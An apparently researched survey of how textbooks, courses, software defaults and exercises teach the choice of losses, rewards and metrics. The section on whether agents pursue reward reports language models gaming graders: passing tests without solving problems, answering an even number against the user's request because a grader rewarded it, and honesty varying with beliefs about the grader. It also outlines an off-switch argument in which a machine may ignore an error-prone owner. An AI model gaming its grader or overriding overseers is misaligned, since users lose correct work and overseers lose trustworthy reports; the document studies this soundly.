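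Other bonuses can change which policy is best. Suppose a goal ten steps away is worth 10 points, with $\gamma = 0.99$. One designer adds a bonus of 1 point for each step towards the goal and no penalty for a step away. Another uses the formula, with $\Phi(s)$ equal to minus the distance to the goal. The table compares the returns for an agent that walks straight to the goal and one that steps forwards and backwards forever.

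| Behaviour | No bonus | 1 point per step closer | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 9.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Steps forwards and backwards forever | 0 | 50.3 | 10.0 |

With the simple bonus, pacing back and forth yields more than twice the reward of finishing. The potential-based bonus adds 10 points to each behaviour, so finishing still yields 9.1 points more than pacing.

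Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the simple version of this problem in the 1990s. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for making progress towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. (The cover of Sutton and Barto's book is based on the trajectories of a simulated bicycle from Randløv's work.) The reward in CoastRunners had the same kind of gap, since the boat kept the points for each target when it came back to hit the target again.

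The formula also allows a safer version of the reward for captures that Sutton and Barto forbid in chess. If the potential is the program's lead in pieces, the program gains points when it captures a piece and gives them back when it loses one. When the game ends, the potential returns to zero, which cancels the points from any remaining lead. This gives the program a hint about how to play without changing what counts as winning.

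Ng and his co-authors also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which adding it makes the best policy worse by the original reward. Their guarantee covers only the best policy, which an agent that hasn't finished learning may not have found. A poor choice of potential can also slow learning. And because the formula preserves the best policy under the original reward $r$, it doesn't correct any mistakes in $r$.

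Instead of teaching the formula, Sutton and Barto recommend a simpler method, putting the designer's guesses into the agent's initial estimates of how good each state is. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that the two methods are equivalent. Sutton and Barto mention potential-based shaping by name only in a bibliographical note on page 480, mainly to stop readers from confusing it with Skinner's method. At least one newer online textbook does give the formula and its proof, and its students are expected to design potentials themselves. Students who rely on the standard book are warned about bonuses but don't learn how to tell which ones are harmful.

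### Goals that no reward can express

All of this advice assumes that a suitable reward exists and that the designer only has to find it. Sutton and Barto state this assumption in section 3.2 as the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. They support it with examples and the observation that rewards have proved flexible in practice. They also admit that their framework may not represent every problem usefully, and in exercise 3.2 they ask students whether they can think of any clear exceptions.

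Suppose a designer wants a robot on a grid to choose any of the four directions and keep going that way. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use this as a simple example of a task that no Markov reward can express when the robot's state is only its position. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state. If the robot may start on any square, all four straight-line policies can be optimal only if each of the four moves is optimal on every square. But then a robot that zigzags also makes an optimal move every time, so it scores just as well as one that goes straight.

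In practice, the designer could get around this quite easily. Rewarding only moves to the right would make the robot keep to one direction, but it would treat the other three directions as failures. The designer could also include the previous move in the robot's state and reward the robot for repeating it. Leaving information out of an agent's state can therefore limit which behaviors a reward can specify.

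Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They built tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal, and the problem became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Real designers don't choose goals at random, so this is weak evidence of how often they will meet the problem. Abel and colleagues also found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is more worrying in practice, because a designer who doesn't know exactly where the agent will operate may need a reward that doesn't exist.

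Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, meaning sequences of what the agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
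- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same event at the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

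The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee that a utility function $u$ can score whole histories. The fifth is new, and it allows that score to break up into rewards for single steps. If $t$ is the first event and $h$ is everything after it, then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount factor may vary from one event to another. The grid task violates the fifth axiom because another move to the right is better than a move up after a move to the right, but the preference reverses after a move up. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove it, but can't reverse it.

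An ordinary kind of goal violates the independence axiom. Suppose a delivery company wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that its safety score averages at least zero. With Bowling and colleagues' numbers, plan A gives 0.5 deliveries and a safety score of 0, while plan B gives 1 delivery and a safety score of −1. The company prefers A because B breaks the rule. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the company follows its chosen plan or plan C, which gives no deliveries and a safety score of +1. Choosing A now averages 0.25 deliveries and a safety score of 0.5, while choosing B averages 0.5 deliveries and a safety score of 0. Both satisfy the rule, so the company prefers B, which gives more deliveries. No single reward can represent preferences that switch in this way, so a designer who adds a fixed penalty for unsafe driving expresses a slightly different goal from the one the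 company stated.

Risk aversion can also cause problems. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best choice is the number the agent didn't receive. An agent that can't remember the first number can't reliably make that choice, but the designer can fix this by adding the number to its state.

Sutton and Barto's second edition came out in 2018, too early to cite either paper. Its last section mentions constraints, multiple objectives and attitudes to risk, but as ways of making optimisation safer rather than as goals that a single reward may be unable to express. Graesser and Keng begin their chapter with the usual view that reward signals define the objective an agent should maximise. Designers can manage the limits once they know about them, and a paragraph on the delivery company would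 be enough to teach the one most useful to know.

### Whether agents pursue reward

In section 3.2 of their textbook, Sutton and Barto write that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward". Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his PhD on reinforcement learning theory, thinks this way of describing reward has misled people. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) opens with the textbook's definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training but needn't become the agent's goal.

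His argument is easiest to see in REINFORCE, a simple training method that Sutton and Barto cover in chapter 13. After the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the return $G_t$ is known, the method changes the agent's adjustable numbers $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The return only determines how strongly the method reinforces the action. The agent may never receive the return as an input, and the formula doesn't require it to have a concept of reward.

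Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen whatever led to the good behaviour, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button and could press it itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because its training has strengthened habits of dealing with trash rather than a desire for button presses. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He expected that training would not usually produce one.

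Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest return, but Turner points out that they require the agent to explore far more than a real one could. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that optimize for reward. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but they mostly want other things. If the goal in a training environment is always the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

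Turner's broader conclusion, which matters more for teaching, is that designers should treat rewards as a schedule of reinforcement and ask which habits each reward will strengthen as the agent learns. Designers usually treat rewards as a statement of how good each outcome is. As he acknowledges, those who use reward shaping already treat rewards as reinforcement, because nobody who gives a bonus for an intermediate step believes that the step is valuable in itself.

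Turner's reading of the textbook is a little uncharitable. "Maximise reward" can describe the standard by which researchers judge a policy rather than the agent's motives. In the comments on his essay, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo said that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner thought. Still, Sutton and Barto call reward "the agent's goal", say that the agent "seeks" to maximise it, and don't warn beginners against taking those words literally.

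Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a more serious objection in the same comments. He argued that if an agent can predict what will earn reward and chooses its actions for that reason, it will tend to score higher than one that just tries to complete the task, because no real reward matches the task perfectly. Training should then favour the reward-seeking agent whenever earning reward and completing the task require different actions. *When is reward ever the optimization target* adds that even REINFORCE can produce such an agent. The training method contains no model of the environment, but the network it trains can learn one and use it to choose the actions that earn the most reward.

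Language models complicate this further, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. *Demand characteristics* compares them with people in a psychology experiment who guess what the experimenter is looking for. A model that already knows about graders, the programs or models that score its output, can reason about what a grader will score highly. If this reasoning leads to a high score, training reinforces it. Turner has since accepted that he overlooked this in 2022, when he was thinking mainly of agents trained from scratch.

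In 2025, language models cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing code to pass particular tests without solving the problem. Many people took this as proof that Turner had been wrong, but the evidence is ambiguous. A model may have learned a habit of skipping difficult tests without ever considering how its graders work, and Turner's account predicts that a faulty reward would produce such a habit.

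The best evidence against him so far comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They wanted to know whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and papers. In one set of documents, graders rewarded a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If $f$ is the style, their measure is

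$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when graders reward } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when graders reward its opposite}$$

A model that follows the other authority would have a negative gap, so a large positive gap means the model follows the grader.

They applied this method to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from the early stages to the late ones, while differences between the other authorities stayed close to zero. The late model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found it couldn't finish the task without it. To check the method, they measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its gap for one coding style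 was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks a late-stage model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model answers 4. It gives up the task to get the reward, which is very close to Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer. But Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour, and they don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks.

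Turner's prediction that trained agents would rarely chase reward now looks doubtful for language models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. His account of what reward does has held up better. Early checkpoints from the o3 run had already had some of the same training but focused much less on the grader, so the tendency must have grown during training. An agent doesn't always learn to pursue its reward, and a designer can find out whether a particular agent has only by testing it.

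## Exercises, datasets and software that supply the objective

Textbooks at least discuss where losses and rewards come from. In most exercises, someone else has chosen the objective before the student starts. This may be a software developer who picked a default, a company that set up a competition, or a lecturer with hundreds of assignments to mark.

### A reward that comes with the task

Gymnasium is a widely used Python library of simulated tasks, or *environments*, for reinforcement learning. A student's program chooses an action and passes it to a function called `step`. The Farama Foundation's reference page for this interface, *Env*, lists what `step` returns: the next observation, the reward, two signals for whether the episode has ended, and some diagnostic information. The beginner's example in the foundation's *Basic Usage* steers a spacecraft towards a landing pad in about ten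 lines of code, and a single line assigns the reward and the other four returned values to variables.

The designer of a reinforcement learning environment has already defined its reward. In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the craft gains points as it approaches the pad and slows down, and loses them as it moves away or speeds up. It gains 100 points for landing safely, loses 100 for crashing, and loses 0.3 for each frame in which it fires its main engine. The 200-point difference between landing and crashing therefore equals the penalty for firing the main engine for about 670 frames. The student chooses the learning algorithm, its settings and the length of training, and can do all of this without knowing that crashes are penalized.

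Users can change the rewards of an existing environment by writing a "wrapper". The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* describes a version that returns four separate numbers, one for landing or crashing, one for shaping, and two for fuel. To train an ordinary agent on it, users have to decide how to weigh fuel use against a safe landing.

Lecturers sometimes explain why they chose the objective they give their students. In Stanford University's *CS224R Spring 2026 Homework 2* (2026), a simulated robot has to pick up a tool and hammer in a nail, and it gets a reward of 1 only when it finishes. The assignment explains that more frequent rewards are difficult to provide for real-world problems. Students then implement the algorithms that maximise this sparse reward.

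### Losses and metrics in a word or less

In scikit-learn, a popular Python library for supervised learning, a student can train a classifier with `LogisticRegression().fit(X, y)` and evaluate it with `.score(X, y)` without naming an objective or a metric. The first call minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on large coefficients, and the second returns the share of correct predictions. By default, every example counts equally and a two-class model predicts the class with the higher estimated probability, a threshold of 50%. With the losses in Bishop's cancer example, the threshold for predicting cancer should be about 0.1%.

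Keras, a library for neural networks, requires students to name a loss, but they can do so with a single word such as `"mse"` (mean squared error). Both Keras and scikit-learn let users specify much more. Scikit-learn can weight one class more heavily than another, predict a quantile, or search for the threshold that does best on a score the user supplies. The shop that needed a 0.9-quantile could get one with a short command if its programmer knew the option existed.

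Teaching datasets usually come with the columns already divided into `X` and `y`, though in principle the student chooses them. Scikit-learn's breast cancer dataset has 212 malignant tumours, coded as 0, and 357 benign ones, coded as 1. The library's recall function, which measures the share of positive cases a model finds, treats 1 as positive. A student who uses it to look for missed cancers will therefore measure the share of benign tumours the model recognises, and a model that calls every tumour benign will score 100%.

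### Competitions with a fixed metric

On Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, the organiser supplies the data, names the target and fixes the metric. The site then ranks entrants by their predictions on examples whose answers it has kept back. One of its practice competitions for beginners asks for the sale prices of houses and uses this metric:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\ln \hat{y}_i - \ln y_i\big)^2}$$

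Here $y_i$ is the price of house $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. Because the metric compares logarithms, predicting $110,000 for a $100,000 house counts as the same error as predicting $1.1 million for a $1 million house. Kaggle gives this as the reason for using logarithms. The metric also gives the same penalty for valuing a house at double its price as for valuing it at half. For a mortgage lender, overvaluing is worse, because a loan against an overvalued house can lose a lot of money, while undervaluing a house may only lose a customer.

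Entrants choose the inputs, the model and often the training loss, so they can learn something about objectives. Training with squared error on raw prices does not match this metric, and an entrant who trains on log prices instead has understood the difference between a loss and a metric. But entrants cannot change the metric, and anyone who thinks it is wrong and trains for a better one will drop down the rankings.

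### Working backwards from behaviour

CS 188, the introductory AI course at the University of California, Berkeley, produced a set of Pacman projects that other universities reuse. In George Mason University's version, *Project 3*, students write programs that calculate the best policy on a grid, and an automatic grader compares their results with the correct ones. The course staff have fixed the grids, rewards and algorithms. The assignment also warns students that the correctness of their work, "not the autograder's judgements", will ultimately determine their marks. This warning is a good lesson about proxies, although that isn't its purpose.

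Two of the questions instead give students a behaviour and ask for settings that produce it. In the longer one, a grid has a nearby exit worth 1 point, a distant exit worth 10, and a cliff with a 10-point penalty. Students set the discount factor, the noise (how often a move goes in an unintended direction) and the *living reward*, which the agent gets at every step before the end. They have to find settings for each of five behaviours, such as taking the distant exit by the safe route, or avoiding both exits and the cliff forever. If no settings work, the correct answer is "NOT POSSIBLE".

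The calculations are simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the agent can reach the nearby exit in $n$ steps and the distant one in $n+2$, with no noise and no living reward. It prefers the distant exit if

$$10\,\gamma^{\,n+2} > \gamma^{\,n}, \qquad \text{that is, if } \gamma > \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$$

A large living reward makes the agent wander forever, like the earlier agent that collected a point at every step. One of the assignment's sample commands sets the living reward to 10 and $\gamma$ to 0.9, so endless wandering is worth up to 100 points, ten times as much as the best exit.

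This exercise teaches that small changes to an objective can produce a completely different policy, which an ordinary implementation task can't teach. It works partly because the computer finds the best policy in about a second, so if the agent does something odd, the student knows that the settings caused it, rather than a failure of learning.

It is still a limited kind of specification, because the lecturer has stated the desired behaviour exactly and the students can't change the values of the exits or the cliff. Noise is part of the environment rather than the objective, and a robot's designer usually can't reduce it by changing a parameter. University of Washington's *CSE 473 AU22 Homework 3* (2022), adapted from the Berkeley material, goes slightly further by having students write a bound on one of the exit rewards that ensures Pacman always chooses partying over studying.

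### Writing a reward from scratch

Students who build their own environment have to write its reward. MATLAB leaves this to the user, and its documentation warns that a poor reward can lead to "unintended behaviors". At least one online course has students write a reward for a lunar lander, then gives them a standard version for the rest of the project.

The Farama Foundation's *Create a Custom Environment*, a tutorial for Gymnasium, opens with a useful list of design questions, including how to measure success. In its example, a small grid, success means reaching a target in as few steps as possible. But the code gives 1 point for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, a short route earns no more than a long one, as in Sutton and Barto's maze exercise. The tutorial later criticises this reward, but mainly because it makes learning difficult.

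One improvement the tutorial suggests is to subtract 0.1 times the distance to the target from the reward at every step. This is harmless on an empty grid, but the tutorial also recommends adding obstacles later, and the new reward can then favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a thin wall separates the agent from a target one square away, and the way round takes 20 steps, mostly about three squares from the target. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting beside the wall forever gives a discounted total reward of −1, while walking round gives less than −2, even with the point for arriving, so the best policy is to stay put. The tutorial includes an automatic check for faulty environments, but this one would pass because the check covers only the code's technical validity.

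### DeepRacer

Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, built a much larger exercise around writing rewards. DeepRacer is a self-driving model car, one-eighteenth the size of a real one, with a simulator for training it. In AWS's *Create a model*, the learner writes a Python function that receives 23 pieces of information at each step, such as the car's speed and its distance from the centre line, and returns a reward. The aim in a time trial is to get round the track as fast as possible. The learner writes a proxy for that aim, trains an agent on it and then sees how the agent does on a separate metric for the true task, which none of the exercises above provides.

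Learners can start from AWS's sample rewards. According to *AWS DeepRacer*, a page from Hochschule Kaiserslautern, a German university of applied sciences, the three basic ones will get a car round the track after a few hours of training. They are less good at making it fast. The table compares the total reward two invented cars would earn for one lap under four of AWS's samples, assuming that the episode ends with the lap. One car follows the centre line at less than 1 metre per second and finishes in 400 steps. The other drives faster and finishes in 200, but spends half of those steps cutting corners, 0.3 track widths from the centre.

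| Sample reward | Slow car | Fast car |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the centre line | 400 | 110 |
| Stay inside the borders | 400 | 200 |
| Stay on the track, with half the reward below 1 m/s | 200 | 200 |
| Bonus for being ahead of a 300-step lap | 400 | 220 |

Without discounting, the fast car wins the race but never gets the higher total reward. All four sample reward functions give the car a reward for each step on the track, so a slower car accumulates more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fast car gets the higher total under the third function, 87 to 49, but the slow car still does under the other three. Learners can also set a higher minimum speed, which solves the problem by making slow driving impossible, without changing the reward.

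Another sample reduces the reward by 20% whenever the car steers too sharply, to stop it from zig-zagging. This is the trial and error that Sutton and Barto describe. In a thread on an AWS forum, *updated reward function to speed up but not working as expected*, a learner had added a bonus of 10 points every 50 steps to make the car faster, but it got slower. A reply suggested that the car was probably earning the bonus regardless of its performance, and that with a discount factor of 0.9 the bonus would barely affect the agent's behavior anyway, because 10 points that are 50 steps away are worth about 0.05 now.

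Other records of what learners wrote are mostly individual cases. For example, *Optimizing Low-Speed Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a student league champion's entry, whose reward combined progress, speed and steering penalties, with weights tuned by experiment. No published study seems to have analysed the rewards of a large group of learners, although AWS must have had hundreds of thousands of them.

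Evidence about what people learned is thin too. *Racing to build your AI skills* (Bromall, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) surveyed students before and after a competition at a private university in Pennsylvania. Average agreement with the statement "I have developed ML models before" rose from 2.61 to 3.45 out of 5, and confidence in being able to write a reinforcement learning model rose from 3.35 to 3.91. However, only 11 of the 43 students who signed up answered the second survey, and all 11 had finished the competition. The questions covered knowledge and confidence in general, so the results don't show whether anyone got better at writing rewards.

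Asperti and Del Brutto (2022), in *MicroRacer*, object that DeepRacer lets users adjust little except the rewards, and they call adjusting rewards "a bad and easily biased way of teaching a behaviour". Their racing game, for students at the University of Bologna, rewards speed and penalises failure. They deliberately give the car little information about its position, to discourage students from designing more elaborate rewards.

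Their objection is consistent with Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what the agent should achieve rather than how, and the table above partly supports it. But they are objecting to bad rewards, and students may need to write a few bad rewards before they can recognise one. The Bologna reward is also a proxy, because speed added up over time measures distance driven rather than progress round the track. A car that weaves therefore earns as much as one that drives straight at the same speed.

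DeepRacer is now much harder to use. HKU SPACE's *The end of an era* (2025), a Hong Kong college's repost of an AWS announcement, reports over 560,000 participants from more than 150 countries in the six years before the official league ended in 2024. The student website closed in September 2025, and HKU SPACE's *Update on the AWS DeepRacer Student Portal* adds that AWS has relaunched the related scholarship programme with a curriculum on generative AI. AWS removed the service from its console in December 2025, so users must now deploy the open-source version of the simulator in their own AWS account. The cars are no longer on sale on Amazon's website.

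### Why teachers supply the objective

Teachers have good reasons to choose the objective themselves. An automatic grader needs a correct answer to compare with the student's, and students who optimise different objectives are hard to mark against each other. Researchers have the same problem when they compare algorithms. DeepRacer avoids this problem by letting learners write any reward they like and ranking them all by lap time, but this works only because AWS has already chosen lap time as the measure of success.

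Time is an even bigger obstacle. To test a reward, a student has to train an agent on it, look at the result and try again. Asperti and Del Brutto note that even relatively simple Atari games can take 12 to 24 hours of training on a standard laptop, so a class that uses them might manage only a few attempts in a week.

Kross and Guo (2019), in *Practitioners Teaching Data Science in Industry and Academia*, found similar pressures when they interviewed 20 data scientists who also teach. These instructors wanted their students to work as professionals do, but had little class time. Kross and Guo describe this conflict mainly in terms of software setup. Ten instructors had students configure their own computers, which was realistic but often chaotic. Five provided a ready-made server, and five used teaching websites that needed no setup. The websites left the most time for data analysis but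 were the least like real work, and their automatic tests sometimes rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones.

Kross and Guo didn't ask about objectives, but their findings on datasets are relevant. One instructor had spent weeks looking for a dataset to teach with. Another, a marine scientist, kept her students' own data out of the classroom so that everyone could learn the same basic skills. That is sensible teaching, but when an instructor picks a dataset to illustrate a technique, the question has already been chosen, whereas students who bring data from their own research have to work out what to ask of it.

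Much of this teaching happens outside degree courses. Five of the 20 instructors taught classes of more than 1,000 people, and all five taught at least partly online. None of the 20 had a degree in computer science, and Kross and Guo report that many new data scientists learn the work on the job from experienced colleagues. Companies also train their staff, and HKU SPACE's *Celebrating the final AWS DeepRacer League championship and road ahead* mentions that hundreds of AWS customers a year held DeepRacer events for employees. People who learn in these ways may never read Bishop or Sutton and Barto, so most of what they learn about choosing an objective could come from the defaults and sample code in their software.

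## Courses and books that teach how to formulate the objective

Some teachers present the objective as something to design, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the best-known general textbook on AI. More than 1,400 schools have used their book, *Artificial Intelligence*. In earlier editions, they defined the goal of AI as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with human designers supplying the utility. In the preface to the fourth edition (2020), they dropped the assumption that the system has a fixed objective and knows what it is.

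### The standard model and its replacement

Russell and Norvig call the older approach, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine does whatever best achieves it, the *standard model*. The term covers much more than AI, since control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists assume people maximise utility.

In the opening chapter of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig accept that designers can give a machine a complete objective for tasks such as chess, where the objective comes with the task. Their harder example is a self-driving car, whose obvious objective is to arrive safely. Every road carries some risk, so a car with safety as its only objective would stay in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of progress, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should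 brake. In a laboratory, designers can correct a bad objective by resetting the system and trying again. Once the system is deployed, a bad objective does harm, and Russell and Norvig argue that the harm grows with the system's intelligence.

Their alternative is a machine that pursues people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. The book's result about off switches shows why the uncertainty helps. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth $U$ to its owner, who knows $U$ although the machine doesn't. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner switch it off. An owner who makes no mistakes will allow the action only if $U$ is positive, so proposing it is worth

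$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U, 0)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

The left side is strictly larger whenever $U$ could be positive or negative. If the machine assigns equal probability to $U = 10$ and $U = -6$, acting at once is worth 2, switching itself off is worth 0, and leaving the decision to the owner is worth 5. The machine therefore has a reason not to disable the switch.

The result depends on what kind of uncertainty the machine has. If it considers $U = 10$ and $U = 1$ equally likely, it gains nothing by asking, and it will act even if the true value is −6. Owners also make mistakes, and in the example the machine does better by ignoring an owner who decides wrongly more than 37.5% of the time. Designers therefore still have to specify which preferences the machine considers possible and how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. Russell and Norvig acknowledge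 much of this difficulty, noting that people's choices come from a complicated mind that is hard to reverse-engineer, and that people may not have consistent preferences at all.

The change affects little of the rest of the book. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that "almost all of the technical material" still follows the standard model, because almost all AI research has. The global edition's table of contents shows about four pages on unknown preferences and three on inverse reinforcement learning, out of more than a thousand. The book also covers *assistance games*, in which a machine tries to achieve a person's objective without initially knowing it. Russell and Norvig put the criticism first, the reverse of Sutton and Barto's order, so a student who starts at the beginning reads it before spending most of the course on methods that follow the standard model.

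### Exercises on preferences and performance

Russell and Norvig moved the exercises for the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* online. Many on the public site date from earlier editions, but some are good practice in specifying objectives. In AIMA Exercises' *question bank*, students have to write a performance measure for activities such as playing soccer, bidding at an auction and knitting a sweater, whereas Mitchell's definition of learning takes that measure as given.

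Another exercise in the bank describes six people using a search engine and asks for a numerical quality measure to suit each one. One person needs a single relevant document and will stop at the first. Another, a lawyer, must find every relevant precedent. A third will read only the first twenty results. Suppose one search engine ranks a relevant document first and eventually finds all ten that exist, but puts only three of them in the top twenty. A second engine puts eight in the top twenty, the first of them in fourth place, but never finds the other two. The second engine is better for the person who reads twenty results and worse for the lawyer and the person who needs one document. Few exercises show as clearly that a metric should depend on what the user is trying to do.

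AIMA Exercises' *Making Simple Decisions* has students measure preferences, starting with their own. They choose between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble until they find the two equally attractive, then plot the result. They also devise a way to measure how much they would pay to avoid a *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Bishop would need this kind of information to justify the loss of 1,000 that his matrix assigns to a missed cancer.

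An ice hockey problem in AIMA Exercises' *Making Complex Decisions* deals with the side effects of a new reward. Teams in the National Hockey League used to get 2 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In 1999, officials wanted more overtime periods to produce a winner, so they gave 1 point to a team that lost in overtime, which raised the total points for a game with an overtime winner from 2 to 3. With the exercise's probabilities, two evenly matched teams would each expect about 1.10 points from playing normally, but 1.45 if they secretly agreed to tie in regulation time and then competed properly in overtime. Students work out when such a pact is rational, then interpret what happened after the change. The percentage of games with an overtime winner rose by 18.2%, but the percentage that went to overtime also rose, by 3.6%.

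The reinforcement learning exercises are more conventional. Most of the 13 in AIMA Exercises either supply the rewards or use a standard environment that defines them, and none covers inverse reinforcement learning. The exercises on simple and complex decisions don't cover the off switch or assistance games either. Lecturers can write their own exercises, but in Prabh's *CSE 518*, a homework for the fourth edition's reinforcement learning chapter, students implement the algorithms using a given penalty of 0.04 per step and a given discount factor of 0.9.

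### Lectures on reward

Brad Knox, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a lecture on choosing rewards in Peter Stone's reinforcement learning course in 2024. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* starts by defining a reward function as *aligned* with a person if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, in the same order as that person does. Most textbooks lack this definition.

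The gambles matter because a reward can rank every outcome correctly and still be wrong. In Knox's example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. But a drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so an agent would choose it over staying parked. The agent would accept any chance of a crash below one in six.

Knox then asks students to write a reward for a robot that should reach a goal on a grid as quickly as possible. His answer is −1 for every step, which makes the return equal to minus the travel time. He compares it with tempting alternatives, such as a reward of −1 only for steps that don't lead towards the goal. On an open grid, the shortest route is still the best policy under this reward, but the designer has to know which steps lead towards the goal. If the goal moves, or the designer has misjudged the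 way round a wall, this reward leads the robot the wrong way, whereas −1 per step remains correct.

Knox's general rule, like Sutton and Barto's, is to reward outcomes rather than methods. He recommends writing an aligned reward before adding any shaping, and keeping the two separate so that the designer can track the real objective during training. The lecture then covers ways to check a reward and Knox's own research on how experts write theirs. It is the most thorough treatment of specification among these lectures, but it is one session in a course on algorithms.

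Michael Hahsler's *Reinforcement Learning Reward Engineering*, a lecture at Southern Methodist University, is built around the section on reward design at the end of Sutton and Barto's textbook. He begins by asking how well a reward expresses the goal and how well it measures progress towards it. Most of his slides are about progress and cover potential-based shaping, bonuses for reaching milestones, and bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states. The learning goals at the end, however, include recognising when an agent has taken a shortcut, exploited its reward, or followed an engineered reward that has displaced the true objective.

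Some of the advice is too reassuring. Hahsler describes one-time milestone bonuses as a simplified version of potential-based shaping, but they lack its guarantee because the agent never has to give the points back. Suppose an exit worth 10 points is five steps away, and the designer gives 1 point for picking up a key that the agent turns out not to need. If fetching the key adds four steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route is worth 9.6 points and the detour about 10.2. Hahsler warns that milestones can mislead an agent. He also says that starting with easier versions of a task involves no reward hacking, since the agent finishes training on the original problem. This is true only if the original reward is sound, which it wasn't in CoastRunners.

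In a March 2025 lecture at the University of Edinburgh, David Abel and Michael Herrmann taught the results of research Abel had led on goals that no Markov reward can express. Students learned to state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. They also learned that, for a small, fully known environment, an efficient algorithm can either find a reward that expresses such a task or show that none exists.

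Students in Edinburgh also spend two minutes working out why inverse reinforcement learning can't identify a single reward. The lecturers cover potential-based shaping, so students learn which bonuses are safe. But the algorithm for finding rewards requires a precisely stated task. The lecture doesn't cover how to turn a vague wish into one, and the readings are optional.

### How engineers learn to formulate a problem

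Engineers also use software to optimise designs, and at least one of their textbooks starts with formulation. Martins and Ning's *Engineering Design Optimization* lists four things that students should be able to do by the end of chapter 1, and one of them is to formulate an optimisation problem. Students learn to begin with a written description of the system and everything it has to do. They then gather information and choose the design variables $x$, the objective $f$ and the constraints $g_j$, which gives a problem in the form

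$$\min_{x}\; f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } j$$

Joaquim Martins and Andrew Ning warn that an optimiser tends to exploit any weakness in the problem formulation. If engineers ask for the lightest structure and forget to set a minimum thickness, the software will make the thickness negative because that gives a negative weight. Martins and Ning consider the first formulation unlikely to produce a practical design, so their book teaches students to expect to examine the result, change the objective, variables or constraints, and run the optimiser again.

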